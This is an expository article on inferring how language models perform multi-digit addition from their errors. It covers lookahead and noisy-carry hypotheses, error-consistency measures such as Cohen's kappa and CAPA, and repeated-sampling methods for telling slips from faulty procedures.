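In their February 2025 preprint, Baeumel and colleagues also compare the hypothesis with overall accuracy on 5,000 two-number addition problems. The digits in a column can have 19 sums, from 0 to 18, and a model following the rule has to guess only when the sum is 9. They calculated that such a model would get the first digit right (18 + 0.5)/19 = 97.4% of the time. Gemma-7B scored 97.1%, or 98.0% when the prompt included one solved example. Mistral-7B scored 94.6% without the example and 97.5% with it. The researchers describe the results as "almost exactly" what the hypothesis predicts.

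This calculation wrongly treats all 19 sums as equally likely. Only one pair of digits sums to 0, and only one sums to 18, but ten pairs sum to 9 (0 + 9, 1 + 8 and so on). If every digit is equally likely, a column will sum to 9 in 10 cases out of 100. The rule is wrong in half of these, so the predicted accuracy is 95%. This corrected figure is not in the paper. The test problems all had answers below 1,000, which slightly changes the frequencies of the digits, but if the numbers were otherwise random, the chance of a column summing to 9 rises only to 10.1%.

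The difference is easier to see in error rates than in accuracy. The hypothesis now predicts errors on 5% of sums, but Gemma erred on only 2.9% and 2.0%. With 5,000 problems, chance would rarely shift the result by more than about 0.6 percentage points. Of the four scores, only Mistral's 94.6% is within that margin of the corrected prediction. The other three are higher than a model restricted to one column should achieve, which agrees with the results on the five smaller sets.

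The published version makes a weaker claim, calling the rule an "upper bound" on the models' performance. But Gemma-2-9B scored 98.8% without a solved example and 99.2% with one, both above even the original figure of 97.4%.

### Adding up to eleven numbers

Adding more numbers should make the rule guess more often, because larger carries can arrive from the right. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the tens column sums to 28 and the ones column could contribute up to 3. The carry into the hundreds might therefore be 2 or 3, and the rule writes 8 or 9. (The answer is 901.)

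For four numbers, the paper counts nine ambiguous column sums out of 37 and predicts 87.8% accuracy. Weighting the sums by how often they occur lowers this prediction too, to 85%, because 3,000 of the 10,000 ways to choose four digits give an ambiguous sum.

These numbers are round because, when the digits in a column are random, the last digit of their sum is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. With *k* numbers, the incoming carry can be at most *k* − 1, so the sum is ambiguous for *k* − 1 of the ten possible last digits. The rule is wrong in half of those cases, which gives a predicted accuracy of 1 − (*k* − 1)/20. Each extra number lowers this by five percentage points, up to a total of ten numbers. Sums of several three-digit numbers often have four digits, in which case the first digit depends on the hundreds column. The hundreds digits in these tests ran only from 1 to 8, but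 the prediction for four numbers still rounds to 85%.

The next table compares both sets of predictions with the first-digit accuracies in the preprint.

| Numbers added | Paper's prediction | Corrected prediction | Gemma-7B, no example | Gemma-7B, one example | Mistral-7B, no example | Mistral-7B, one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.4% | 95% | 97.1% | 98.0% | 94.6% | 97.5% |
| 3 | 92.9% | 90% | 85.1% | 96.5% | 87.8% | 93.8% |
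| 4 | 87.8% | 85% | 83.4% | 90.7% | 79.2% | 81.4% |
| 5 | 82.6% | 80% | 80.4% | 83.9% | 72.3% | 70.8% |

With one solved example, Gemma scored above both predictions in every row. Without an example, both models fell far below them as the sums got longer. For seven numbers, the corrected prediction is 70%, but Gemma scored 36% and Mistral 51%. For eleven numbers, the formula gives 55%, but Gemma scored 12% and Mistral 5%.

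Baeumel and colleagues suspect that the models did worse because they had seen few sums of eight or more numbers in training. If so, something other than a limited lookahead causes most of the errors on the longest sums. The low scores are compatible with the hypothesis if it only sets an upper bound on accuracy, but then they provide little support for it, since a model that was bad at addition for any reason would also score below the bound.

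### Matching a curve and matching the errors

Even a perfect match with an accuracy curve would be weak evidence, because very different patterns of error can produce the same score. In the five sets, Mistral got the first digit right about 74% of the time on sums with a 9 in the tens column. If such sums make up a tenth of all problems and the model makes no other errors, its overall accuracy should be 97.4%. Baeumel and colleagues got the same figure by assuming that the model guesses correctly half the time and that a 9 comes up once in 19 sums, two wrong assumptions that cancelled out. Mistral's actual score without an example was 94.6%, so about half of its errors on the 5,000 sums must have come from something that the five smaller sets did not reveal.

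Almost any account of errors also predicts a gradual decline in accuracy, since longer problems offer more chances to go wrong. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 on addition and on replacing the letters in a string, and fitted the same formula to the accuracy curves for both tasks. Replacing letters involves no carrying, so a good fit cannot reveal how these models carry. Raju and Netrapalli likewise model errors in general terms. They imagine a network with the right design for the task but slightly wrong internal settings, which does not require any particular step to be faulty.

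Predictions about individual problems are much easier to refute than predictions about the overall score. Suppose a model gets 95 out of 100 two-number sums right. If its errors were random, they could occur on any of the sums. Under the lookahead hypothesis, all five errors should be among the ten or so sums with a 9 in the next column, and each wrong first digit should be off by exactly one. If the errors are on other sums, the hypothesis is wrong even though the score matches the prediction. Two models can also have equal scores but fail on different problems, so researchers need to measure error consistency as well when comparing them.

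### Testing a revised hypothesis on new problems

Baeumel and colleagues formed their main hypothesis from the probes, then wrote five new sets of problems to test it. But they added two other explanations only after seeing the errors they explain: that Gemma-2-9B defaults to carrying in ambiguous cases, and that models compensate for a wrong first digit. An investigator who can keep adding such explanations will eventually fit any set of answers, much as DEBUGGY could find a combination of bugs to fit a single child's test. Each added explanation therefore needs its own predictions, tested on new problems.

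An experimenter could easily test the idea about compensation by giving a model the text "246 + 155 = 3", where the first digit is already wrong, and letting it continue. If the model still works column by column, it should write 01. If it compensates by getting close to the correct sum, 401, it should write something like 91 or 99. The experimenter could repeat this for hundreds of sums, including ones where the model normally gets the first digit right.

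To find out how far a model looks ahead, an experimenter could keep the tens column's sum at 9 and vary the ones column's sum from 0 to 18. The one-digit rule predicts the same error rate throughout, because it ignores the ones column. A model that takes both columns fully into account should make no errors on these sums. If a model makes a noisy estimate of the whole incoming carry, as *The Shape of Addition* proposes, its errors should be most common when the ones column sums to about 9 or 10.

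Sums such as 171 + 230 = 401 would add a useful check. The tens digits sum to exactly 10, so the one-digit rule always carries correctly, but a noisy estimate could easily fall just below 10 and miss the carry. Bie and colleagues found that newer models sometimes fail to carry at a 10. If those failures include columns whose digits sum to 10 without an incoming carry, the one-digit rule cannot explain them.

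## Measuring whether two systems make the same errors

Two networks that each get 90% of a set of sums right may fail on the same sums or on completely different ones. A high count of sums on which both are right or both are wrong doesn't show that they make the same errors, because the count is high for any two accurate systems. Even if their errors are unrelated, both networks will be right on about 81% of the sums and both wrong on about 1%, so their results will match on about 82%.

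*Error consistency* corrects for this chance agreement. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, calculate it with Cohen's kappa (κ), a statistic that social scientists use to compare two people's ratings. They apply it to two lists that record only whether each answer was right. If the systems have accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂, the agreement expected by chance is

expected = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

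and kappa is

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Kappa is 1 when the two records are identical, 0 when they match as often as expected by chance, and negative when the systems tend to fail on different items.

Suppose systems A and B each get 100 of 1,000 items wrong, and 60 of those items are the same:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 860 | 40 |
| A wrong | 40 | 60 |

Observed agreement is 920/1,000 = 0.92 and expected agreement is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, so kappa is 0.10/0.18, or about 0.56. If the errors were unrelated, both systems would be wrong on only about 10 of the same items.

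Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret a kappa of 0.56 between two equally accurate systems as the value that would result if system B copied system A's success or failure on 56% of the items and succeeded or failed independently on the rest.

Geirhos and colleagues developed the measure to compare people with image-recognition networks. In one test, they used pictures of objects with the surface texture of other objects. Pairs of people had an average kappa of 0.33. ResNet-50, a standard network, had a kappa of 0.07 with people and 0.71 with CORnet-S, a network modelled on the brain. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these networks were very likely using different strategies.

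### Accuracy gaps and scarce errors

Two systems with different accuracies cannot have identical records, because the weaker one must fail on some items that the other gets right. If their accuracies differ by *d*, their records can match on at most a share 1 − *d* of the items. For a given gap, the expected agreement is lowest, at (1 − *d*²)/2, when one accuracy is as far above 50% as the other is below it. From these two facts, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, derive an upper bound:

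κ ≤ (1 − *d*)² / (1 + *d*²)

A gap in accuracy of 10 percentage points between two systems limits kappa to 0.80, a gap of 30 points to 0.45, and one of 50 points to 0.20. The limit is lower when both systems are accurate. If one is right 95% of the time and the other 85%, kappa cannot exceed 0.46, even if the weaker system fails on every item that the stronger one gets wrong.

Qian and colleagues reanalysed the answers that people and networks gave to line drawings in the 2020 study. The people were much more accurate, which at least partly explains why their kappa with the networks was so low. The networks had learned 1,000 categories and the people chose from 16, so Geirhos and colleagues averaged each network's probabilities over the matching categories, which biased the networks toward some of the 16 answers. When Qian and colleagues instead trained a separate classifier to read each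 network's answer from its internal state, the high kappa between networks fell substantially. Scoring can also make language models appear to share errors. If a scoring script cannot parse numbers that contain commas, it will mark the same correct answers wrong for every model that writes them that way.

Kappa is undefined when both systems get everything right, because the formula then divides zero by zero. If only one is perfect, kappa is 0 however well the other does. Kappa is also unstable when errors are rare. If two networks each get 5 of 1,000 sums wrong, kappa is 0.60 when they share 3 of those errors but 0.40 when they share 2.

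Klein and colleagues measure this uncertainty by bootstrapping. From a test of 1,000 items, they draw 1,000 at random, allowing repeats, and recalculate kappa. They do this many times and take the range containing the middle 95% of the results. For systems A and B, a standard approximation gives a range of about 0.47 to 0.64. With 100 items and the same error proportions, it would be roughly 0.3 to 0.8.

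Many earlier comparisons had not reported such intervals. Klein and colleagues calculated them for a 2021 benchmark that tested 52 networks and several people on distorted photographs. The benchmark's main conclusion, that people agree with one another more than the networks agree with them, still held. The ranking of the networks was much less certain, because every network's interval overlapped with its neighbours'. Klein and colleagues also estimated intervals for Brain-Score, which ranks networks by their resemblance to the brain, and found that any of the top ten could be in second place.

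Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 items per system and an accuracy of around 75%, and no more than 90%. Experimenters can usually bring a network's accuracy into that range by making the sums longer, but this may change which systems look alike. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) compared two families of image network with people. One family was closer to people on mildly distorted pictures, and the other was closer on severely distorted ones. A single kappa calculated over easy and hard items together would hide this reversal.

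### Scoring a candidate that guesses

An investigator can also calculate kappa between a network and a candidate algorithm, but this works badly when the candidate includes random guessing. Suppose a candidate correctly predicts that a network will get 900 of 1,000 sums right and guess on the other 100, with an even chance of getting each one right. Suppose also that the network gets 50 of those 100 wrong.

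To calculate kappa, the investigator has to turn each coin flip into a definite prediction. If all 100 count as predicted errors, the records match on 950 sums. The expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86, so kappa is 0.09/0.14, or about 0.64. If the candidate instead flips its own coins, it gets about 50 of the 100 wrong and shares about 25 of those errors with the network, which lowers kappa to about 0.47. The second method imitates the network more faithfully but gives a lower kappa. Two runs of the network would also have a kappa of about 0.47 if it flips its coins afresh each time.

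A better score is the *likelihood*, the probability the candidate assigns to the results actually observed. If the candidate treats the sums as independent, the investigator multiplies its probabilities for each one. Here the candidate assigns a probability of 1 to each of the 900 correct answers and 1/2 to each result on the other 100, so its likelihood is (1/2)¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. A rival candidate that assigns a 5% chance of a random slip to every sum also predicts the network's overall accuracy correctly. But its likelihood is 0.05⁵⁰ × 0.95⁹⁵⁰, or about 10⁻⁸⁶, so the network's record is about 10⁵⁶ times more probable under the correct diagnosis.

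A candidate's likelihood is of little use unless it is compared with a rival's. The coin-flip candidate scores (1/2)¹⁰⁰ whether the network gets 50 or 90 of the 100 difficult sums right. If it gets 90 right, a rival that expects 90% accuracy on those sums would make the record about 10¹⁶ times more probable. A rival could also do better if the errors only look random. If the network gets 50 sums wrong, a candidate that could predict which ones could have a likelihood close to 1. For the lookahead hypothesis, a candidate that used the ones column might be able to do this.

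The same method works for complete answers. A candidate that predicts 402 or 302 for 147 + 255 scores lower if the network writes 392. If the candidate gave 392 a probability of 0, this one answer would make the product 0. The investigator can prevent this by reserving a small probability, perhaps 1%, for all the answers the candidate does not predict, much as DEBUGGY allowed for slips.

### Giving the same wrong answer

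Kappa computed from right/wrong records can also make two different procedures look identical. One child might always subtract the smaller digit from the larger, while another borrows without reducing the next column. Both get the same problems wrong, so their kappa is 1, even though their wrong answers differ.

*Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (Xu, Bikakis and colleagues, 2024) proposes *misclassification agreement*, which is kappa calculated on two systems' answers to the items they both get wrong. The agreement expected by chance depends on how often each system gives each answer on those items. If one system labels 30% of them "cat" and the other labels 20% "cat", both would answer "cat" on 6% (30% × 20%) if their answers were independent. Adding up these products for all possible answers gives the expected agreement.

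For sums, the investigator first has to describe each error by its relation to the correct answer, because there is no fixed list of answers like "cat" and "bear". Suppose two networks both get the same 60 sums wrong, each time writing one digit that is either one too low or one too high. Each network's digit is too low in 48 cases and too high in 12. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, or about 41 of the 60 errors. If the networks actually agree on 54, kappa is (0.90 − 0.68)/0.32, or about 0.69.

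A baseline that treats all nine wrong digits as equally likely would be misleading here. It would predict about 7 matches among the 60 errors, so even 41 matches would look like strong evidence of a shared fault. But two unrelated networks could get 41 matches just because both usually write a digit that is too low.

Even the networks' own answer frequencies do not account for all chance agreement, because different problems tend to produce different wrong answers. When a column sums to exactly 10, for example, a carrying mistake will usually make the digit in the next column one too low, whatever method the network uses. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, therefore estimate chance agreement separately for each question. To compare two of their 38 models, they calculate how often the wrong answers of the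 other 36 coincide on that question. If most models give the same wrong answer, two models' agreement on it counts for little.

This baseline limits the measure's use for diagnosing algorithms, because it hides errors that all the models share. If all 38 models used the same faulty procedure, they would all give the same wrong answers, and the baseline would count that agreement as chance. The measure can only show that two models are more alike than models in general.

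### Shared errors among language models

Researchers have studied shared errors mostly because people increasingly use language models to check other models' work. A model that makes the same mistake as another is likely to mark the other's wrong answer as correct.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they calculated how often the two chose the same wrong option when both were wrong.

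| | Helm | HuggingFace |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Average agreement when both are wrong | 60% | 42% |
| Agreement if models chose wrong options at random | 33% | 13% |

Almost every pair of models agreed more often than random choice would predict. Pairs from the same company agreed more than other pairs, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on HuggingFace, after controlling for accuracy and the other characteristics in the analysis. More accurate models also agreed more on their remaining errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

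A few pairs were so similar that a common origin seems likely. Two Llama models, one built on a closely related version of the other, gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions they both got wrong. For Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, the figure was 99.87%, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking them. Both models were wrong on about 3,000 of the 14,042 questions (22%), and their answers differed on only about four of those. Difficult questions alone seem unlikely to produce such a close match.

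*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) uses a measure called CAPA, which includes each model's probabilities for all the options. If one model gives two options probabilities of 49% and 51%, and another gives them 51% and 49%, their predictions are almost identical, but comparing only their top choices would count this as complete disagreement. CAPA instead calculates how often the two models would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities, then corrects for chance in the same way as kappa. The chance baseline assumes that a model spreads its wrong answers evenly, because options A to D have no fixed meaning from one question to the next.

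CAPA still undervalues shared uncertainty. If two models both split their probability evenly between the same two options, their answers will agree only half the time. In the earlier example of 900 certain answers and 100 coin flips, two identical models would have a CAPA of only about 0.48 on questions with four options. CAPA is reasonable for comparing models, but likelihood is better for testing whether a candidate has the right probabilities.

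Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in its group. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. The researchers considered whether question difficulty might explain this trend, but similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, which makes that explanation unlikely. This result does not explain why the models share errors.

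Tieman and Markou measured how similar their 38 models were outside the test questions. They gave the models 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well a file-compression program could shorten two models' responses together. Responses with many patterns in common compress better as a pair. After allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning, they found that pairs of models whose responses had less in common shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. The association was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22. Tieman and Markou caution that their measure describes the models' output, not the computation inside them.

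### Why a shared error need not mean a shared algorithm

Geirhos and colleagues point out that two sorting programs, Quicksort and Mergesort, always produce the same output using different algorithms. Two systems can also make the same errors because some problems are hard for almost any method.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 sums are very long and the rest are short. Two networks add in entirely different ways, but each gets 80 of the long sums and 20 of the short ones wrong. If their errors are unrelated within each group, they will share about 64 errors on the long sums and hardly any on the short ones. Their kappa will be about 0.60 over all 1,000 sums, which is higher than for systems A and B above, but about 0 over the long sums alone.

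Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, show algebraically that kappa measures this sort of shared difficulty. For a model and a group of people, kappa is a rescaled covariance between the model's success on each item and the proportion of people who got it right. It is high if the model fails on the items that people find hard, for whatever reason. They tested 45 models on 80 silhouettes of objects. Four of the models, including Claude Opus 4.6, matched people's errors at least as closely as people matched one another's. They do not take this as proof that the models see as people do. They also used far fewer pictures than the 1,000 that Klein and colleagues recommend.

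An investigator can account for known sources of difficulty by building them into the chance baseline. *HumanVQA* (2026), a comparison of people and models on questions about images, estimates chance agreement by simulation. For each model, it creates 100 simulated responders with the same accuracy and places their errors at random. For addition, a similar simulation could shuffle errors only among sums of the same length. It could do the same for sums with the same number of carries. Any agreement above this baseline would need some explanation other than length or carries.

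Identical wrong answers are harder to attribute to difficulty, but they can have other causes. In a multiple-choice test, one wrong option may be much more plausible than the rest. Xu and colleagues (2024) note that when students choose the same wrong option, they may share a misunderstanding or the question may be ambiguous. Two language models may have been trained on the same mistaken web page. Giving the same wrong answer to a sum is better evidence of a shared method than choosing the same wrong option, because a sum has many more possible wrong answers. This holds only if several different methods wouldn't all produce that answer.

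Two systems can also use the same strategy without sharing more errors than chance predicts. Two children who both use the correct method of subtraction, and make occasional slips at random, will have a kappa of about 0. Geirhos and colleagues say that zero error consistency implies that two systems are not using the same strategy, but this is true only if the strategy causes the errors.

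## Telling slips from faulty procedures

Before inferring a procedure from a network's errors, an investigator needs to know whether those errors came from a faulty procedure or were slips. This was hard with children, who usually answered each problem once, so DEBUGGY could only estimate which errors were slips. A network can answer the same sum hundreds of times without its earlier answers affecting the later ones.

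### Repeating the same problem

Suppose a network samples its answers from its output probabilities and gets 100 of 1,000 sums wrong. If the investigator runs those 100 sums again, about 10 should be wrong again if errors are equally likely on every sum, and all 100 should be wrong again if the sums fully determine the errors.

A result of 40 could mean that the network fails 40% of the time on each of 250 difficult sums, or that it always fails on 40 sums and made 60 slips elsewhere. Running the 40 sums a third time would distinguish these explanations, because we would expect about 16 errors under the first and 40 under the second.

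Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use repeated answers to split a model's error on a question into a consistent part (bias) and a part that varies from run to run (variance):

error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues split a model's error into bias and variance in several ways. The simplest for whole answers uses the Brier score, which measures squared distances. An answer of 247 becomes a list with a 1 for "247" and a 0 for every other possible answer. Bias² is the squared distance between the correct answer and the model's average answer. Variance is the average squared distance between the individual answers and that average. They call variance's share of the total error *error-incoherence*.

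The table applies this to three invented sets of 30 answers to 542 − 389 = 153.

| Answers in 30 runs | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 247 every time | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0% |
| 153 in 18 runs, 247 in 12 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 60% |
| 153 in 18 runs, 12 different wrong answers | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.63 | 78% |

In the second row, the average answer is 0.6 for 153 and 0.4 for 247, so bias² is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. A wrong answer has an error of 2, and 40% of the answers are wrong, so the total is 0.80.

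Error-incoherence is an unreliable guide to whether errors are slips. Every wrong answer in the second row is 247, which is what a child would write by always subtracting the smaller digit from the larger. This strongly suggests a faulty procedure, but 60% of the error counts as variance. When a model's wrong answers to a question are all the same, its error-incoherence equals the share of runs it gets right. A network that switched between a bug and the correct method would therefore look incoherent, even though each of its wrong answers was predictable.

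Hägele and colleagues took at least 30 samples per question. This gave stable averages over a set of questions, but it is a small number for diagnosing errors on a single question. If a model gets a sum wrong in 15 of 30 runs, its true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 68%. When a network writes its answer directly and the investigator can see its probabilities, reading off the probability of each wrong digit is easier than sampling. With a model that reasons in writing first, the investigator has to rerun the whole process for each sample.

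For their science and general-knowledge questions, Hägele and colleagues used ten different sets of solved examples in the prompt and drew three answers with each. If a model's answer changed between runs, the change in examples might have been the cause.

Their main finding was that error-incoherence increased with the length of a model's reasoning. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Even on the same question, runs with longer reasoning were more incoherent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate. None of the tasks was arithmetic, so this does not show that long sums fail in the same way.

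They also averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each question. As expected, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged, while the bias stayed the same. An investigator can use this as a further check, because taking the most common of many answers should remove occasional slips, while a bug that appears in most runs will remain.

### Changing the prompt

A procedural bug should persist when the prompt changes in ways that do not affect the faulty step. If a model drops a carry in 145 + 255, it should also drop it in 255 + 145, because column addition does not depend on the order of the numbers.

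Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, used this kind of test on counting. They showed 205 models strings of identical items, such as the letter "a" separated by commas, and asked how many there were. They then estimated where each model's method broke down, defined as the length beyond which it was wrong more often than right. In 284 of 296 measurements, the model's first error was an isolated slip that did not mark this limit. The limit itself was fairly stable, typically varying by between 0.7% and 6% when they repeated the test five times around it in nine models.

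One model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, often gave answers that were exactly 100 too low. It might have counted correctly and lost the hundred when writing the number, so Dai and Fan changed the format of the answer:

| Format of the answer | Errors past the limit | Exactly 100 too low |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary number | 47 | 32 |
| English words | 62 | 31 |
| Digits separated by spaces | 58 | 42 |

The error persisted in all three formats, so it probably did not occur when the model wrote the final number. However, the model reasons before it answers, and it may have lost the hundred during that reasoning.

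Other changes had large effects. One leading model could count 89 items separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs (§). A general counting procedure would not depend on the separator, so at least part of the limit must come from how the model processes the text.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) repeatedly tested 18 models on 544 easy questions, arranged in groups of four closely related prompts. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeats and related prompts. For every group, these models could get a right answer within four tries, so most of their failures were lapses in something they could do. The result is weak evidence about arithmetic, because only 12 questions tested simple arithmetic and 73% of the wrong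 answers involved visual perception.

### Where the errors fall in long additions

An investigator with only one answer to each problem can still look for patterns in where the errors fall. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie and colleagues generated 100 pairs of random numbers at each length from 1 to 100 digits and gave all 10,000 sums to each model. They ignored commas, and if a response contained several numbers, they graded the one closest to the correct sum.

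They defined two main kinds of error. A *misalignment error* occurs when a model seems to have shifted one number sideways before adding. For 555,555 + 123,456, moving the second number one place to the right gives the same digits as 5,555,550 + 123,456 = 5,679,006, so any wrong answer that begins 567900 would count. The test allows shifts of up to ten places in either direction and requires the first six digits to match. At most 20 of the roughly one million possible six-digit beginnings qualify, so a random answer would match only about 0.002% of the time.

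In a *close carry error*, the leftmost wrong digit is one too high and the column to its right sums to 9, or it is one too low and that column sums to 10. These sums include any incoming carry. In 11 + 19 = 30, the ones column sums to 10, so an answer in the twenties is a close carry error. In 199 + 199 = 398, the tens column sums to 19, so there is no close carry even though the answer contains a 9.

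The two definitions cover most of the errors:

| Model | Errors that fit either definition |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% |

Claude Opus 4.1 made mostly close carry errors, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 made mostly misalignment errors, which may be related to how the models split numbers into tokens. Across all the models, 9,347 errors were just close carry errors, 8,081 were just misalignment errors and only 543 were both.

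The close carry definition is looser, so chance matches are more of a concern. About 20% of columns are close carries, and in each, only one of the nine possible wrong digits fits, so a random wrong digit would match about 0.20 × 1/9 = 2.2% of the time. This baseline may be too low, because a model could tend to write digits that are off by one for some other reason. If such errors were equally likely to be too high or too low, about 10% would match by chance, which is still far below the share of Claude's errors that matched.

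An error can match the definition without showing which column the fault began in. In 345 + 155 = 500, the ones column sums to 10, and so does the tens column once the carry is added. A model that loses the carry from the ones column should write 490, and one that loses only the carry from the tens column should write 400. Both answers count as the same kind of error because the definition considers only the first wrong digit.

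The latest models make far fewer errors. *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) tested ten language models on 220 arithmetic problems, including sums of 10 to 1,000 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 217, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 216 and Gemini 4 Argon solved 207. These three models' errors were all on the 40 sums with 300 or 1,000 digits, which contain roughly 5,200 close carries. Even if GPT-6.1 Sol's three errors were all close carry errors, it failed at only about one close carry in 1,700. Repeating the *AI-rithmetic* analysis on such a model would take thousands of very long sums.

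### Whether one failure predicts another

If a model sometimes loses its place or switches to a worse method, its errors should cluster in certain answers. Independent slips should not. Bie and colleagues tested this by assuming that a model fails at every close carry with the same probability *p*, regardless of what happened at earlier ones. The probability of getting a sum with *n* close carries right is then

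(1 − *p*)ⁿ

and the probability of getting exactly *i* close carries right before the first error is

*p*(1 − *p*)ⁱ

They selected sums with exactly 15 close carries, typically about 75 digits long, and left out answers with other kinds of error. For each model, they chose the value of *p* that matched its overall error rate on these sums. This left no free parameters when they compared the predicted and actual positions of the first error.

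For example, a model that gets half the sums right has a *p* of about 4.5%. Its first error should come at the first close carry in 4.5% of the sums and at the fifteenth in only 2.4%, because many answers already contain an error by then.

Now suppose another model works perfectly on half of the sums but fails at 20% of the close carries in the other half. It would get about 52% of the sums right, so the formula would give a *p* of 4.3%. But its first error would come at the first close carry in 10% of the sums, more than twice the predicted 4.3%. The test can therefore detect this sort of clustering.

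The actual positions were often close to the prediction, especially for Gemma 3 27B. The main exception was at the end of the sum, where several models were less likely to fail at the last close carry than at earlier ones and were generally more accurate on the final digits. A single value of *p* cannot explain this.

The test stops at the first error, so it doesn't show whether one error makes another more likely in the same answer. An experimenter could find out by replacing the wrong digit with the correct one and letting the model continue. If the model had lost track of its position, it should fail more often than usual at the remaining close carries.

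Even if failures in different columns are independent, the digits further to the right could determine exactly which close carries fail. Because those digits vary unpredictably in random sums, the failures would still look random.

### A noisy estimate of the carry

*The Shape of Addition* proposes that the digits further to the right do affect the risk. The researchers gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. The model always wrote its most probable digit, and they stopped it at the first mistake so that earlier errors could not cause later ones.

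Their explanation uses the *carry potential*, the value of all the columns to the right in units of the current column. If *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are the sums of the digits in those columns, the carry potential is

Φ = *r*₁/10 + *r*₂/100 + *r*₃/1,000 + …

In 123 + 392 + 136 = 651, the tens digits sum to 14 and the ones digits to 11. The carry potential for the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, which rounds down to the correct carry, 1.

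In this account, called the noisy quantization model, the network estimates Φ with a random error ε and then rounds down:

carry = ⌊Φ + ε⌋

The random error follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of σ. The network gets the carry wrong when the error pushes its estimate past a whole number. If δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point, the probability of this is

P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

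where Q(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds *z*. The first term covers estimates that fall too low and lose a carry. The second covers estimates that rise too high and add one. When σ is 0.05, a carry potential of 1.51 is about ten standard deviations from the nearest whole number, so an error is extremely unlikely. At exactly 1, the estimate is as likely to fall below the boundary as above it, and the error rate is 50%. (The formula also gives 50% at a potential of 0, but this makes little sense, since the carry would have to be −1.)

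The researchers plotted Qwen3-4B's error rate against the carry potential. As predicted, errors were common when the potential was near a whole number and rare when it was halfway between two. The best fit had a σ of about 0.05 and accounted for 80% of the variation in the error rate (R² = 0.80). It included only off-by-one errors, but these made up 93% of the errors at the position the researchers studied most closely. Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B showed the same pattern, with R² values of about 0.7.

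The formula worked less well for the first and last digits of the answer. It also does not predict the amount of noise. The fitted σ rose from 0.05 for sums of three numbers to 0.12 for four and 0.25 for five. At 0.25, the formula predicts errors on almost 5% of digits even halfway between two whole numbers. The account may apply only to addition, since *Close enough?* (2026) found a different pattern of errors in small models doing multiplication.

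"Noise" is a slightly misleading name here, because Qwen3-4B always chose its most probable digit and so would give the same answer if a sum were repeated. The noise is variation between different sums with similar carry potentials. Something about the digits or their positions must cause that variation, even if nobody has found out what.

For sums of two numbers, the noise model also explains why close carries are risky. A column that sums to 9, including any incoming carry, gives the digit to its left a carry potential between 0.9 and 1, and a column that sums to 10 gives one between 1 and 1.1. With a σ of 0.05, the error rate at a close carry would range from about 2% to 50%, depending on the columns further right, and would average about 20%. The independence test in *AI-rithmetic* would detect little more than this average, so its results are compatible with the noise model.

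### Steering and correcting the model

*The Shape of Addition* also changes the network's internal state directly. It uses columns whose own digits sum to 3, 13 or 23, so that a carry of 1 produces a 4 and a carry of 2 produces a 5. It then calculates the direction from the average state for a correct 4 to the average state for a correct 5, and pushes four example states along it until the digit changes.

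| Digit written | Carry potential | Correct digit | Push needed to change the digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.62 | 4 | 0.5 towards 5 |
| 5 | 1.96 | 4 | 0.1 towards 4 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 5 | 0.3 towards 5 |
| 5 | 2.36 | 5 | 0.5 towards 4 |

The two wrong digits, both with carry potentials close to 2, needed smaller pushes than the two correct ones. This fits the noise model, but there are only four examples. The researchers intervened in the last layer, just before the network output its digit. Pushing a state from "4" towards "5" there would probably change the answer however the network had computed the carry, so the small pushes mainly show that the network was close to outputting the other digit.

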